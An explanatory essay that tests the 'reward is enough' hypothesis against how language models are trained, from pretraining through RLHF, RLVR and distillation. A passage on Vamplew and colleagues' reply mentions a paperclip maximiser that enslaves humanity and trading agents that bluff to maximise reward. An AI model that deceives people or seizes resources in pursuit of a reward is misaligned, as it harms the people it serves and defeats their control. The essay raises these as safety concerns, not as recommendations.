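# Language-model training as a test of "reward is enough"

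## Rewards and the stages of language-model training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it is doing, and training adjusts the system to increase that number. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward by an agent in its environment. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a single-number reward cannot account for all of intelligence, and that building a general AI on one would risk unsafe or unethical behaviour even if it worked.

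Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, are a concrete example for both sides to argue over. Developers train them in stages, and only some stages use a reward.

### Agent, environment, policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70 degrees Fahrenheit. The thermostat is the agent, the part that makes decisions. The room, the heater and the weather outside are part of the environment. At each step the agent observes the temperature and takes an action, either switching the heater on or off. The environment then returns a new temperature and a reward, which is 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

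Silver and colleagues define the agent as only whatever makes the decisions, so even a robot's body belongs to the environment. Sutton and Barto also place the calculation of the reward outside the agent in *Reinforcement Learning*, the teaching slides that accompany their textbook, reasoning that the agent cannot change it arbitrarily.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action. For a thermostat, "heater on below 70 degrees, off otherwise" is a policy. More generally, a policy gives a probability to each action in each situation. An untrained thermostat might start by giving every action the same probability, so the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, learning shifts the probabilities towards the actions that led to more reward.

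The agent has to maximise its cumulative reward, the total over time. Suppose that six readings in a row are 65, 67, 69, 71, 73 and 71 degrees. The rewards are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1, for a total of 3. Heating the room at 65 degrees brought no reward at the next step, only at the one after, so an agent that considered only its next reward would have had no reason to do it. Designers often give later rewards somewhat less weight, which is called discounting. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth, the total for the same six readings is about 2.1.

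### One number or several

The thermostat's reward is a scalar reward, a single number that measures only comfort. Suppose the owner also wants to save fuel and has two policies to choose from. Over a day, the generous policy gives 20 comfortable hours and runs the heater for 12 hours, while the frugal policy gives 15 comfortable hours and runs the heater for 5. A vector reward has one number for each objective. With heating hours counted as negative, it is (20, −12) for the generous policy and (15, −5) for the frugal one. Neither policy is better on both objectives, so the vector alone does not determine which to prefer.

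Scalarization settles it by combining the scores into one number, most simply by a weighted sum. If an hour of heating counts as much as an hour of comfort, the generous policy scores 8 and the frugal policy 10. If an hour of heating counts for half as much, the scores are 14 and 12.5, and the order reverses. Only the weights, which somebody had to choose, differ between the two cases. The sum also loses information. With equal weights, a score of 10 could mean 15 comfortable hours with 5 of heating or 22 with 12, and a learner that receives only the total cannot tell these apart.

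Silver and colleagues say that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and Vamplew and colleagues grant that the scores can be added up. They disagree about how much is lost by adding them. Sutton, one of the 2021 paper's four authors, asks in his teaching slides with Barto whether a scalar reward is an adequate notion of a goal. Their answer is "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible".

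### How developers make an assistant

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. In the terms above, the text so far is the observation and the next-token probabilities are the policy.

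Language-model training resembles the thermostat only loosely, though. In the usual setup for training on human preferences, as Lambert describes it, the action is a whole answer, the reward comes once per answer, and the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the model has just written. Each of the thermostat's decisions, by contrast, changes the temperature it faces next. Training on long tasks with tools, where the model must respond to the results of its commands, is closer to the textbook picture. The thermostat also starts with random behaviour, whereas a language model already has a great deal of ability when it receives its first reward.

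The usual stages, described below, are known mainly from developers who publish their methods. According to Lambert, the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training.

| Stage | What goes in | What training does | Source of the signal | Does the model act and get a score on its own output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trillions of tokens of web pages, code and other text | Raises the probability of the token that actually comes next | The text itself | No |
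| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with example answers | Raises the probability of the example answer, token by token | Whoever wrote the examples: people or another model | No |
| RLHF, building the reward model | Pairs of answers with a verdict on which is better | Teaches a separate model to score the preferred answer higher | Human judgement, or an AI's judgement in its place | No |
| RLHF, reinforcement learning | Prompts | Raises the reward model's score, with a charge for drifting from the starting model | The reward model | Yes, usually with one score per answer |
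| RLVR | Prompts whose answers a program can check | Raises the checker's score | A checking program | Yes, usually with one score per answer |
| Merging by on-policy distillation | Prompts and several specialist models | Brings the model's token probabilities closer to a specialist's | The specialist models | Yes, with a signal at every token |

**Pretraining** uses by far the most data of any stage. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models, trained the larger model in its latest series on 33 trillion tokens (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). At every position in the text, the model predicts the next token, and training slightly adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is always the next token in the text.

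The result is a base model, which continues text but does little else on request. Lambert gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. The model continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar. The name is right, and the rest resembles the stray text that surrounds such a sentence on the web. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built with the later training stages included, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

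**Supervised fine-tuning** keeps the prediction task but changes the text to prompts followed by good answers. The model learns the question-and-reply format and some basic skills from these examples. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed, needed roughly 10,000 of them. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them generated by other models such as GPT-4o. Training measures the probability the model assigns to someone else's answer. The model writes no answers of its own during this stage, so it can't learn from the consequences of its own mistakes.

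**Reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF) is the first stage to use a reward. Its developers wanted to train for qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as a helpful tone. People compare two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any answer with a single number. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. The training signal now applies to an answer as a whole and, unlike imitation of good examples, can discourage answers as well as encourage them.

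Developers have since varied this stage. Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, trains the assistant directly on the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. For tasks that no simple program can check, DeepSeek uses the same network to write the answers and to grade them against written criteria, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports using only a minimal set of human annotations. This arrangement is in tension with Sutton and Barto's reason for placing the reward outside the agent.

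**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards**, or RLVR, replaces the judge with a program. The program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs tests on code the model has written. The reward may be pass or fail, or may give partial credit. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of such training, Verma (2026) writes that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, scored by a learned judge, and RLVR teaches judgement, scored by a program.

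Lambert traces the name to his team's work on Tülu 3 in autumn 2024, where this stage was a small final run on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek's R1 then made the method famous by giving it a far larger role. Even so, R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5 per cent of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the underlying model. According to Lambert, post-training (all training after pretraining) has grown dramatically since then, so the R1 ratio is a poor guide to current models.

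**Merging** is the newest stage. Several developers now train a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and must then combine the specialists' skills in a single model. The obvious methods, such as averaging the specialists' parameters or fine-tuning one model on each field in turn, often improve one field while making another worse, which the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) calls a see-saw effect.

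Many developers have adopted on-policy distillation. The student model writes an answer, and a specialist model, acting as teacher, supplies its own probabilities at each token of that answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The developers of Solar Open 2 send each prompt to exactly one of twelve specialists. They did not simply fine-tune the student on text written by the specialists because, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), a student that has seen only a teacher's text gets no guidance in the situations its own mistakes lead to. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers, each already trained with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and dropped the final round of mixed reinforcement learning it had used for its previous model. NVIDIA also uses on-policy distillation, according to the survey of earlier work in *Branch and Consolidate*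 (2026).

This stage resembles reinforcement learning in that the student is scored on text it generates itself, and imitation in that the scores measure agreement with a teacher. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this signal with the one used in RLVR by describing what each leaves out. In RLVR, a checking program gives one verdict on a long piece of work, without showing which step was wrong. A teacher scores every token but doesn't consider whether the answer is correct. Some developers combine the two signals, while others keep them strictly separate. *Motif 3* (2026), for example, reports that its developers switched off the checkers while seven specialists taught the final model.

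### Variations in the order

Developers follow a less tidy sequence than the table suggests. DeepSeek made R1 by fine-tuning a base model on filtered samples of reasoning, then running a long stretch of RLVR. It next had the resulting model write many answers, selected the good ones and returned to supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. A last round of reinforcement learning used both checkers and reward models. The second round of fine-tuning blurs one of the table's distinctions, since the demonstrations came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

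Meta's Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on consumer hardware, differs from the table at both the start and the end of training. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a post-training process with on-policy distillation from one larger model in the middle and reinforcement learning at the end, using reward models, checkers and measures of task success together. For the first 95 per cent of pretraining, the model learned to match the larger model's probabilities for the next token. It learned from the actual next token alone only for the last 5 per cent.

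## What "reward is enough" claims and what training could show

Silver and three colleagues, all then employed by DeepMind, published *Reward is enough* in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* (volume 299, article 103535). The paper makes two claims. The first, which they call the reward-is-enough hypothesis, is about why intelligent beings have the abilities they have. The second is a conjecture about how to build such a being, and it could be false even if the hypothesis is true.

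### One reward, many abilities

AI researchers have often given each ability its own objective, so that a vision system learns to label objects and a language system learns to parse sentences. Silver and colleagues propose that a single reward can produce all of these abilities, provided the world is complex enough to require them. In one of their examples, a squirrel's reward is to minimise hunger. To do that well, it has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the hiding places. Memory needs no separate reward, because forgetting where the nuts are would leave the squirrel hungry. They argue that the single goal also explains how the abilities come to work together, which separate objectives do not explain.

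"Reward is enough" then considers an almost trivial reward, +1 for each round pebble an agent collects. To collect a great many, the agent may have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent new tools and eventually build a corporation. The example also supports the claim that the choice of reward matters little, since many different rewards would require much the same abilities in the same world.

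This argument depends mostly on how rich the environment is. An agent with the same pebble reward would need almost no intelligence if it were alone in a room with a bucket full of pebbles. According to slides for a McGill University course on the paper, "Interaction + Goals are enough" may be a better title, and most environments in reinforcement-learning research are not rich enough.

In a footnote, "Reward is enough" distinguishes its hypothesis from the older reward hypothesis, which holds that a cumulative scalar reward can express every goal. Someone who doubts the reward hypothesis can still accept that pursuing one simple goal would produce a great deal of intelligence.

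### Learning by trial and error

Nothing so far explains how an agent becomes good at collecting pebbles. In AIhub's interview *What is AI?* (2021), Sutton said that reward is enough "for the problem", "not for the solution". For the solution, Silver and colleagues conjecture that powerful agents learning by trial and error in a complex environment will in practice develop general intelligence. They do not guarantee how much experience this would take, and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

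The leading example in "Reward is enough" is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its reward was 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate methods. AlphaZero learned all of them from the final result, discovered new opening sequences and played safe when it was ahead. The same algorithm learned about piece mobility and king safety when applied to chess.

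Roitblat, an early critic, objected in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that AlphaZero's designers had already solved much of the problem by supplying the rules, the range of possible moves, a tree search and the self-play setup. He argued more generally that reward selects among actions but cannot create them, just as a mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly like a bat.

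This objection does little to weaken the hypothesis. Silver and colleagues allow for knowledge that comes before experience, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn, and they say designers can build such knowledge into artificial agents. The objection is stronger against the conjecture, because trial and error is a less impressive path to general intelligence if people must first supply most of the intelligence.

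Language models make Roitblat's question partly measurable. An untrained model could produce any text, including a correct proof, because it gives every token some probability. But it would almost never produce one, so a program that checks proofs would have almost nothing to reward. Pretraining makes good answers likely enough that the model produces some to reward. Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning gives some idea of how much the reward added, but not of what the reward could have achieved without pretraining.

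Alexander (2021), in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, pointed out that "Reward is enough" had not considered the ability to design reinforcement-learning agents. If people can do this, a general intelligence should be able to, so he asked whether any environment gives an agent an incentive to do it. The pebble argument suggests that some do, because a well-designed assistant would gather more pebbles. But that answer is a little too easy, since the same reasoning would support the same conclusion about almost any useful skill without an experiment.

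### Prediction, imitation and stored data

"Reward is enough" discusses large language models. Silver and colleagues credit next-word prediction with significant success on problems that researchers had often studied separately, from grammar to summarisation and dialogue, but say that it may not be sufficient for language in full. They note that people speak while doing other things, such as carrying an awkward object together, and that they speak to achieve something, as when a salesperson learns which words sell. People also face situations that no collection of text covers, such as having to work out how to guide a population through a new disease.

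"Reward is enough" also objects more broadly that prediction of any kind may help an agent understand its experience but provides no principle for choosing actions. A model might predict equally well what a careful doctor and a quack would say next, but those predictions don't determine which of them it should imitate. A base model does have a policy, but that policy continues the text so far in a typical way, and any goal it appears to serve comes from that text.

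"Reward is enough" takes a more favorable view of imitation, granting that one might imagine all the abilities of human intelligence emerging from enough human data. But it doubts that imitation would extend to goals that humans do not have, environments that humans do not live in, and creative solutions that nobody has demonstrated. It raises the same doubt about learning from any fixed dataset, which it expects to be enough only for problems that the data already largely solve. For example, a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that can act, however, can test its knowledge where it is weakest and try things that appear nowhere in the record.

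These passages can be tested more directly than the hypothesis. A model that learned only from stored text and then solved problems far outside that text would contradict them, even if the squirrel argument remained sound.

Other passages make the paper easier to reconcile with how developers train assistants. Silver and colleagues count human judgement, even a thumbs-up, as a possible source of reward, and recommend it for goals that people can recognise but not define. They also allow an agent to use additional signals, such as predictions of what it will observe or the behaviour of others, as long as these help it gain future reward. One could describe pretraining as such a signal, but only loosely, because it finishes before the first reward arrives and the model learns about everything in the text, whether or not that knowledge later helps it gain reward.

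The paper's account of general intelligence fits language-model training even less well. It describes one agent maximising one reward over a continuous stream of experience in a single complex environment, but an assistant is trained on separate prompts, often with different rewards for different kinds of task. Silver and colleagues treat multi-objective learning as a special case, and argue that a solution to the general problem of maximising one cumulative reward will also solve the special cases.

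### The reply from multi-objective researchers

Vamplew and colleagues reverse that last argument. A single reward is a vector with one entry, so a method that handles vectors also handles scalars, but not the other way round. They object to restricting reward to one number, not to reward itself.

Some readers thought Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley had invented the restriction to scalar rewards. The three reply in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that *Reward is enough* defines a reward as scalar, and report that Sutton told them after a talk in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". Sutton was less categorical in the AIhub interview. He said that reward might have to be multi-dimensional, "but maybe not", and that he would keep the single number as his null hypothesis for as long as he could.

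Part of the case against a single reward number is mathematical. A weighted sum of objectives can never select certain good compromises, whatever the weights. Some preferences also cannot, in general, be expressed as a single number, such as a strict priority on safety in which no amount of comfort makes up for any loss of safety.

The essay *Reward Is Not Enough* raises a more concrete difficulty, which is that a single reward can affect two decisions a designer would want to control separately. Suppose a bird learns to sing from a reward that rises with the quality of its song, and also decides how long to practise and how long to look for food. A larger reward for good singing may improve the song, but it also makes singing more attractive compared with eating.

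Vamplew and colleagues also argue that agents must adapt when preferences change. In the thermostat example from the previous section, an agent that has learned the comfort and heating hours of each policy can switch from the generous policy to the frugal one as soon as fuel becomes expensive, while an agent that has only received the combined score has to learn again from a new one. A chat assistant complicates this argument, because a user can state new priorities in the prompt and the assistant may follow them without further training, though experiments would have to test whether it does so reliably.

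They find the same need for several objectives in animals. Pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. They accept that evolution optimises for one thing, reproductive fitness, but point out that it produced creatures with many drives. The brain may convert these drives into something like a common currency, they add, but the exchange rate changes with circumstances: food is worth more to a hungry animal. One number could still drive each decision, provided that the animal keeps recomputing it from drives that remain separate.­

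Vamplew and colleagues' last argument is about danger. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource. Silver and colleagues list bluffing among the social skills that maximising reward may require. Vamplew and colleagues imagine software agents that trade home-generated electricity for their owners, and object that bluff bids would be unacceptable even if they earned the most reward. They want designers to keep safety and other concerns as separate objectives, so that people can inspect and adjust the trade-offs. They acknowledge that this would not guarantee control over a superhuman system.

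The argument from danger relies on part of the hypothesis it is meant to oppose, because a pebble collector threatens people only if a simple reward can produce planning, persuasion and technology. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a scalar reward is enough for knowledge, learning and imitation, and that it can give rise to the development and use of language. They do not concede this for more complex cases, such as persuading someone while keeping that person's trust. They also accept that an agent with one external reward might develop several internal ones, as evolved animals did, but think it more practical for designers to build them in. Much of the remaining disagreement is therefore about which systems people can build well and safely.

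### What would count as evidence

Roitblat's most serious objection was that the argument is circular. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and reward measures success at achieving them, then reward maximisation explains intelligence about as well as a "dormitive property" explains why opium puts people to sleep. Sutton gave this objection some support when he told AIhub that a general ability to maximise reward is intelligence "almost by definition". A reader commenting on the post by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley made a related complaint, that the paper's arguments would equally support the claim that physics is enough.

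Part of the hypothesis is empirical. If earning a high reward in some world requires language, then any agent that earns one there has language by definition. But whether simple rewards in rich worlds do require language is an open question. An agent that gathered as many pebbles as anyone could hope for, and never learned to communicate, would be evidence that they do not. One such case would do little to settle the question, because a defender could reply that the environment was too poor or the agent too weak.

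A model that learns grammar by prediction, without reward, shows that reward is not necessary for grammar. This does not contradict the hypothesis, which is only that reward is sufficient. Silver and colleagues come closer to claiming necessity when they write that reinforcement-learning agents may be the only feasible solution in environments as complex as the natural world. Success without reward weakens that claim, as well as their doubts about prediction and stored data.

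If the prediction objective counts as a reward, so does any other training loss with a minus sign in front of it, and every successful training run confirms the thesis while none could count against it. A 2023 blog summary of *Reward is enough* leans towards this reading, presenting language models as the latest example of many abilities arising from a "scalar language modelling objective". Silver and colleagues reject it. They grant that a designer can induce any behaviour by choosing a reward for it, for example by rewarding grammatical sentences, but they make the much stronger claim that abilities arise implicitly from the pursuit of some other goal. Pretraining also lacks an agent acting in an environment, since the next token in the training text stays the same whatever the model predicts.

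The word "implicitly" matters for the later stages too. If people reward politeness and the model becomes polite, the training has worked, but this is little evidence for the hypothesis. Better evidence would be a model developing a skill that the reward never measured, such as checking its intermediate steps when it was rewarded only for correct final answers.

The table applies these distinctions to language-model training.

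| Claim | Made by | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities arise implicitly from one reward in a rich environment | Silver and colleagues | Training on a simple reward produces skills that the reward does not measure and the starting model lacked | Models earn high rewards on varied, demanding tasks without gaining broader skills |
| Trial-and-error learners will reach general intelligence in practice | Silver and colleagues | Reinforcement learning produces broad ability with little human data beforehand | Gains stay within what pretraining had already made likely, however long the training |
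| Language modelling may not suffice for language in full | Silver and colleagues | Models trained only on prediction fail at purposeful conversation until they learn from its consequences | Such models converse purposefully in new situations without that learning |
| Prediction gives no principle for choosing actions | Silver and colleagues | A base model pursues a goal only when a prompt or further training supplies one | A base model pursues stable goals that neither supplied |
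| Imitation and stored data reach little beyond what they contain | Silver and colleagues | Models find solutions by trial and error that training on the same data alone does not yield | Models trained only on stored data solve problems far outside it |
| Intelligence is robust to the choice of reward | Silver and colleagues | Very different rewards lead to similar general abilities | Modest changes to the reward decide which abilities appear |
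| Combining objectives in a weighted sum loses useful trade-offs | Vamplew and colleagues | Methods that keep scores separate reach better compromises than any weighting tried | A well-chosen weighted sum does as well on the same objectives |
| A single fixed reward leaves agents slow to adapt to new preferences | Vamplew and colleagues | Assistants need retraining when priorities change | Assistants trained on one combined score follow new priorities from an instruction |
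| Maximising a single objective is dangerous | Vamplew and colleagues | Raising one score harms what it leaves out, and separate objectives reduce the harm | Separate objectives bring the same harm, or a single score brings none under heavy training |

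## Pretraining by prediction

Pretraining gives a language model most of its knowledge and skill before it receives any reward, so it is the stage hardest to reconcile with "reward is enough". A defender can reply that predicting the next token is already a kind of reward maximisation, or that developers could add reward to pretraining. Judging either reply requires knowing what the training objective does at a single token.

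### The next-token loss

At each position in a document, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. The loss for the document is the sum over all positions:

loss = −log p(token 2 | token 1) − log p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) − …

Suppose each word in the sentence "The squirrel buried the nut" is one token. After reading "The", an early model might give "squirrel" a probability of 1 in 1,024. It might then give "buried" 1 in 64, "the" 1 in 2 and "nut" 1 in 4. With base-2 logarithms, the losses are 10, 6, 1 and 2 bits, which total 19. (Developers normally use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.) If training raises the probability of "nut" to 1 in 2, the total falls by one bit.

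The model gives each token a raw score, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. At the last word, the loss pushes the score of "nut" up with a strength of 3/4, which is 1 minus its probability. It pushes every other token's score down with a strength equal to that token's probability. "Acorn", at 1 in 8, gets a downward push of 1/8, even though squirrels also bury acorns. Other documents will contain "acorn", and over the whole body of text the pushes balance when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs.

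During pretraining, the model predicts each word from the original text before it, even where its own predictions differed from that text. If it predicted "acorn" where the text has "nut", it still uses "nut" to predict the next word. Researchers call this teacher forcing.

### What a base model can do

DeepSeek tested the larger of its V4 models after pretraining, before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In most tests, the prompt contained a few solved examples, so that a correct answer was the natural way to continue the text. The table compares some of the results published in *DeepSeek-V4* with those of the previous base model, as percentages.

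| Test | What it asks for | Solved examples in the prompt | DeepSeek-V3.2-Base | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects | 5 | 87.8 | 90.1 |
| Simple-QA verified | Short factual answers | 25 | 28.3 | 55.2 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 3 | 87.6 | 87.5 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 8 | 91.1 | 92.6 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 4 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
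| HumanEval | Short programs that must pass tests | 0 | 62.8 | 76.8 |
| BigCodeBench | Programs that use software libraries | 3 | 63.9 | 59.2 |

DeepSeek measured these scores itself, and some of the questions may have been in the training text, since MMLU, MATH and HumanEval have been public since 2020 or 2021. Even allowing generously for that, training on one objective produced factual recall, algebra and working code without a separate objective for any of them. This resembles the pattern that Silver and colleagues expected from a single simple goal, although here the goal is prediction instead of reward, and the model learns from a very large body of text instead of an environment.

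However, a pebble-collecting agent would have to discover algebra, whereas a language model's training text contains millions of worked examples of it. The scores therefore do not resolve Silver and colleagues' doubt that such training can solve problems the data do not already largely solve. The comparison with the older base model is somewhat consistent with that doubt. Scores nearly doubled on factual recall but did not change on the reasoning puzzles and fell on one of the programming tests. But the newer model has both more than twice as many parameters and a revised corpus, so one can't attribute the pattern to either.

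DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base is also not a pure case of learning without reward, because its pretraining text probably includes behaviour that reward shaped in earlier models. In the later part of pretraining, DeepSeek added agentic data, meaning records of tasks that a model carries out step by step with tools. Developers usually get such records by running a model that has already been through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also filters out web pages that programs generated in bulk, but the filter is unlikely to catch every paragraph that somebody copied from a chat assistant.

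The model learns from human text by prediction, even if reward maximisation produced that text. A defender of the hypothesis could argue that it produced all human text, because people, too, write in pursuit of reward. Reward would then explain what the writers learned, but not how the model learned it from them.

### Information in a token and in a verdict

Prediction extracts much more information than reinforcement learning from the same amount of computation. The essay *bits per sample* calculates this by multiplying the number of samples a method gets for a given amount of computation by the number of bits in each sample. Reinforcement learning on long answers yields few samples and few bits per sample, since the model may have to write tens of thousands of tokens to get one reward.

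A pass/fail mark carries at most 1 bit, and only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits per attempt. When 1 attempt in 100 succeeds, the success carries 6.6 bits, but each of the 99 failures carries only about 0.014, because everyone expected it. The average is about 0.08 bits. The four predicted words of the squirrel sentence carried 19 bits between them. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) puts the ceiling for a single token at the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which for DeepSeek-V4's 128,000 tokens is about 17 bits. A well-trained model gets much less than that from ordinary text, most of which it can guess.

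The gap becomes enormous for long tasks. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* uses the example of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. If o3 writes around a million tokens per attempt, a pass/fail reward provides less than 1 bit of information per million tokens.

Reinforcement learning works on language models, even though this accounting implies that it should hardly work. One reason is that bits measure how uncertain an outcome was, regardless of how useful it is. A random ten-digit telephone number on a web page carries 33 bits, and almost none of them will help the model with anything else. A single bit about whether a proof is correct concerns exactly what the developer wants. That bit can also change a lot of behaviour at once, because the update makes every token of a successful answer more likely. The model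 has already generated those tokens, so the feedback is needed only to select them.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) directly compares learning by imitation with learning from reward. The Harvard team trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They trained some copies further on worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Other copies saw no solutions and got only a pass/fail reward for the final answer. From 10 billion tokens of pretraining onwards, the copies trained on reward alone did better on the first attempt than copies that had imitated one solution per problem. Imitation also lowered scores on general tests unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 percentage points, while reward training left them essentially unchanged.

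More text did help. When Bansal and colleagues supplied all the solutions they had, about 23 per problem, training by imitation became more likely than training by reward to produce at least one correct answer in 8 or 32 attempts. They note that that many solutions are rarely available.

### Whether prediction is already reward maximisation

The claim that prediction is a kind of reinforcement learning has a respectable derivation behind it. A standard way to train a policy π is to follow the gradient of its expected reward, the direction in which small changes to the parameters raise that reward fastest. For a single choice among tokens, this policy gradient is

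sum over all tokens a of π(a) × r(a) × ∇log π(a),

where r(a) is the reward for choosing a, and ∇log π(a) is the direction that makes a more likely. Now let y be the token that the document actually contains. Set the reward to 1/π(y) for choosing y and to zero for anything else. Every term in the sum disappears except one:

π(y) × 1/π(y) × ∇log π(y) = ∇log π(y).

Training on the next-token loss moves the model in exactly this direction. *GFT* (2026) repeats the derivation for whole answers in supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss, and describes the result as a degenerate case of reinforcement learning with an extremely sparse reward.

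The factor 1/π(y) makes the reward depend on the model's own probabilities. In the example, the model would get a reward of 4 for "nut" and 1,024 for "squirrel", because it had given "squirrel" a much lower probability. The rewards shrink as the model improves, but its expected reward at each position is π(y) × 1/π(y), which always equals 1. The two methods take the same step, but one can hardly describe the learner as maximising a quantity that never changes. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) makes the general point that, when such coefficients are held fixed during each step, the gradients are the same but the objectives may differ.

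Without the factor, the reward is 1 for reproducing the recorded token. The learner then has something to maximise, but maximising it leads to a different policy from the one the next-token loss produces. Suppose that the text continues with "nut" 60 per cent of the time and "acorn" 40 per cent. Always choosing "nut" earns the most reward, because it matches the text 60 per cent of the time. The next-token loss instead produces a policy that chooses each word in proportion to its frequency in the text, which matches only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model trained on the plain reward would stop producing "acorn", along with every other reasonable continuation that is not the most common.

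One can instead treat the whole set of probabilities as the model's action and the negative loss as its reward. The objectives then agree exactly, but the same reasoning turns every training loss into a reward by adding a minus sign, which is the drawback described in the previous section.

Whichever version one prefers, two features of reinforcement learning are missing. First, the model's choices do not affect what it sees next. A wrong prediction leaves the rest of the document unchanged, so the model cannot learn from the later effects of its choices. Second, the model does not try out actions of its own. The document supplies the right answer at every position, so training needs no sample of the model's behaviour, and a continuation better than the recorded one is not rewarded. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* notes that one can rewrite the choice of a single token as the model's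 own action, but the preceding text still comes from the data. Sutton denies that next-token prediction gives a model a goal at all.

Pretraining and training with a reward also have different targets. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining as moving the model towards a fixed target, the distribution of texts in the dataset. With a pass/fail reward, the target is the model's own distribution of answers with the failures removed. That target changes whenever the model does, so in principle it can move away from anything in the original data.

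*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) presents the most ambitious version of the equivalence. It proves that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a method for inferring from an expert's behaviour what reward the expert seems to be pursuing. A fine-tuned model therefore contains an implicit reward for every token. Li and colleagues extracted that reward and used it for a round of reinforcement learning, which made the model better at following instructions. This result goes beyond the purely formal argument by showing that the implicit reward is useful. It also suggests that the missing features matter, because the improvement came once the model wrote its own answers and was trained on their scores.

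### Attempts to put reward into pretraining

In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue that models should be pretrained with reward instead of prediction. They suspect that prediction encourages models to learn surface patterns, and that later reinforcement learning cannot fully correct this.

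To separate reasoning from memory, researchers tested six models on simple tasks in two obscure programming languages, with the rules in the prompt. In Brainf**k, which has eight commands that act on a tape of memory, the average score was about 12 per cent. After ten examples, GPT-4o printed a two-letter word correctly in 13 per cent of cases, compared with 65 per cent for o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained extensively with reinforcement learning. o1 also copied a short string correctly in 95 per cent of cases, while GPT-4o never did, but o1 sorted a list of five items in only 1 per cent of cases. In Befunge, where a program can run in any direction across a grid, o1 lost its advantage. GPT-4o printed slightly better than o1 after ten examples, and both scored zero on the factorial and Fibonacci tasks. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show what current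 models can do, and a difference between two commercial products is weak evidence about pretraining.

Han and colleagues' experiment with the board game Go is better controlled. On a 9×9 board, an agent that learned from reward alone won every game against one that had imitated the top 100 human players. It won 66 per cent of games against an agent that had first imitated and then learned from reward under a KL penalty, which discouraged moving away from the imitated style of play. When the penalty was five times as heavy, it won 92 per cent. Much of the handicap seems to come from the penalty, and they accept that without it, and with unlimited training, the two kinds of agent that learned from reward could end up with the same policy.

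Go also has a small set of legal moves, and every game ends in a result. Han and colleagues call reinforcement learning from scratch in natural language infeasible, since an untrained model choosing among some 40,000 tokens would almost never write anything worth rewarding. They propose, but have not tried, starting with artificial tasks that have a tiny vocabulary and gradually enlarging it. Their own test used a language model already trained by prediction. The model had to pick out vectors at right angles to a given one, and scored 89 per cent before further training. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 93 per cent, whereas fine-tuning on answers alone followed by reinforcement learning lowered it to 80.

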